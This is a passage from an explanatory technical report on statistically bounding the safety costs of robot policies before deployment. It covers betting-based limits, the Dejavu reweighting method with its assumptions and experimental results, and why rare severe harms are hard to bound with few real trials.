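With the largest allowed bet, $\lambda = 1/(1-m)$, each clean run multiplies the capital by $1/(1-m)$. Ten clean runs at $m = 0.26$ bring it to 20.3, so the method gives the same limit as the exact formula for clean trials. But one run with the maximum cost would reduce the capital to zero, so practical methods use smaller bets. With half the largest bet, ten clean runs give a limit of 41%.

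The betting limit is useful because it holds for all the checks together, so a developer can recalculate it after every run and stop as soon as it looks good. A developer who did this with an ordinary 95% limit would approve too many unsafe robots, because each check is another chance for an unsafe robot to pass by luck.

### How Dejavu works

The methods so far require the developer to run the new policy for real before knowing whether it is safe. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess released in November 2026, tests a new policy using only real runs of the current one:

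1. Start with a policy that is safe, meaning that its average real cost is within the limit. The developer may know this already or can check it with the betting method.
2. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the current policy and penalising large departures from it. Then freeze the candidate.
3. Take real runs of the current policy and reweight their costs to estimate what the candidate's would have been.
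4. Calculate an upper limit on the candidate's average cost with the betting method.
5. Deploy the candidate if this limit is below the permitted cost. Otherwise, collect more runs of the current policy and check again, until the candidate passes or the data budget runs out.
6. Repeat for the next candidate with a new share of the permitted error.

The reweighting uses no simulation. Suppose the current policy passes a table on the left in half of its runs, with an average cost of 2, and on the right in the other half, with an average cost of 6. Its average cost is 4. The candidate policy would go left in 75% of runs, so left-hand runs get a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and right-hand runs get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The candidate's average cost is therefore 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 3.

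For a run with many decisions, the weight on the cost at step $t$ is the product of all the ratios so far:

$$w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the candidate policy does. The product can become very large if the policies differ much, so step 2 keeps them close.

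The shares in step 6 prevent errors from accumulating over a robot's lifetime. If every update had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, at least one such mistake would be more likely than not after 14 updates. In the simplest scheme, successive tests get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of a fixed error budget. These fractions add up to 1, so the total stays within the budget however many updates follow.

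Dejavu wastes less of the budget by passing a successful test's share on to the next test. If the approved policy was safe, the test made no mistake for the budget to cover. If it was unsafe, the failure has already happened and the budget covers it. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5% for all updates together, plus 2.5% for the chance that the initial policy was unsafe.

A poor simulator mainly wastes data, because it proposes candidates whose real cost is either above the limit, so they should fail, or only just below it, so they take many runs to approve. Even a good candidate needs a lot of data, because the betting method has to allow for the largest possible weighted cost. That maximum was about 272 with the settings for two of the three test tasks. At that maximum, approving a candidate with a real cost of 3 against a limit of 5 would take at least 800 real runs on average, at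 a 5% error level.

### What Dejavu assumes, and the evidence for it

The guarantee requires the real runs to be independent and the real world to stay the same. The current policy must also have some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. Data from a robot that always does the same thing in the same situation therefore can't be used to test a different policy.

The developer also must not use the current policy's real runs, or the results of earlier tests against them, to train or choose candidates. This limits feeding recent real data back into a simulator, though the developer may still use data from policies it has already replaced.

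Tangri and Calliess also assume that the weights never exceed a known maximum. Dejavu cuts any larger weight down to that maximum, which can make the candidate look safer than it is. They measure the effect of this cutting by the average weight afterward, which should be 1. It was 0.98, 0.92 and 0.80 in their three tasks, so the assumption failed to some extent in all of them. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the candidate's cost could be up to 20 higher than estimated, in a task with a limit of 5. The real error was probably much smaller, but the proof does not rule out an error of 20.

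All the experiments were simulated and used the same three tasks as the SPiDR tests described earlier. Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic and repeated each experiment 20 times. Dejavu stayed within its permitted failure rate in all three tasks and earned more reward than SPiDR. An older method that also tests policies before deployment was safe but barely improved on the initial policy. Training directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit.

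This is encouraging, but even a perfect record in 20 repetitions would only show that the failure rate was below 14%, so the experiments cannot confirm the promised limit of 10%. Dejavu also used about 8,000 to 10,000 "real" runs per task. A company with 100 household robots, each doing 20 tasks a day, could collect that many in five days of ordinary use. At six minutes per run, a laboratory with one robot would need more than a month of continuous running.

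### Future homes and average homes

A limit from any of these methods applies to scenes like those in the real trials. Luo and colleagues note that developers often collect data mostly from interesting or dangerous situations, which would distort an average for ordinary use. In household data, runs in the same home are also not independent. Ten thousand runs in 20 homes give a precise estimate for those homes but only a rough one for the next thousand customers. Treating each home as one data point would reflect that uncertainty better and give a much wider interval.

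The limit also covers only the average, so a robot can meet it and still have a very high cost in a few homes. A developer can set separate limits for homes with stairs or small children, but each group then needs its own real trials.

### Rare and severe violations

The earlier examples of uncounted damage showed that limiting the counted cost does not limit the harm. For common damage, the developer can fix this by letting $F$ be the measured damage in each real run, for instance in money, and keeping the simulated violation count as $G$. The paired estimate then applies to damage directly, and if the count predicts damage poorly, the only effect is a wider interval.

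This does not work for rare injuries. If one run in 1,000 ends in a severe violation, a set of 100 paired runs has a 90% chance of containing none. Every real cost in the set is then zero, so the estimated variance is also zero, and a method that relies on that estimate, as *Sim2Val* does, gives an interval of zero width. The exact formula for trials with no violations still gives an upper bound of 3% on the violation rate.

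Better statistics cannot close this gap unless the developer assumes something about the simulator. A hazard could cause a violation in 2.9% of real scenes but never appear in simulation. One hundred pairs would still all be clean about 5% of the time, and the simulated results would be the same as if the hazard did not exist. A method that is valid for every simulator must allow for such a hazard, so adding simulation cannot make its limit lower than the one from clean real trials alone.

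Even when the real trials contain some violations, simulation may only modestly reduce the number of trials needed. If a rare event is equally common in simulation and reality, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is roughly the share of real events that the simulator reproduces in the same scene. A simulator that reproduces half of them would save a quarter of the real trials, but the developer may need thousands of times more trials than it can afford.

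Counting severe events more heavily makes the cost a better measure of harm but harder to bound with a few trials. Suppose a crushing impact counts as 200 units and can happen at most once in a run. Showing that such impacts add less than 0.1 units per run on average would take about 6,000 runs without one. If the impact counted as 1 unit, it would take about 30.

Dejavu has the same difficulty with rare events, because it can only reweight recorded runs of the current policy. If the current robot has never carried a pan of hot oil past a child, the records contain no such run, and a candidate policy that would do so has to be tested another way.
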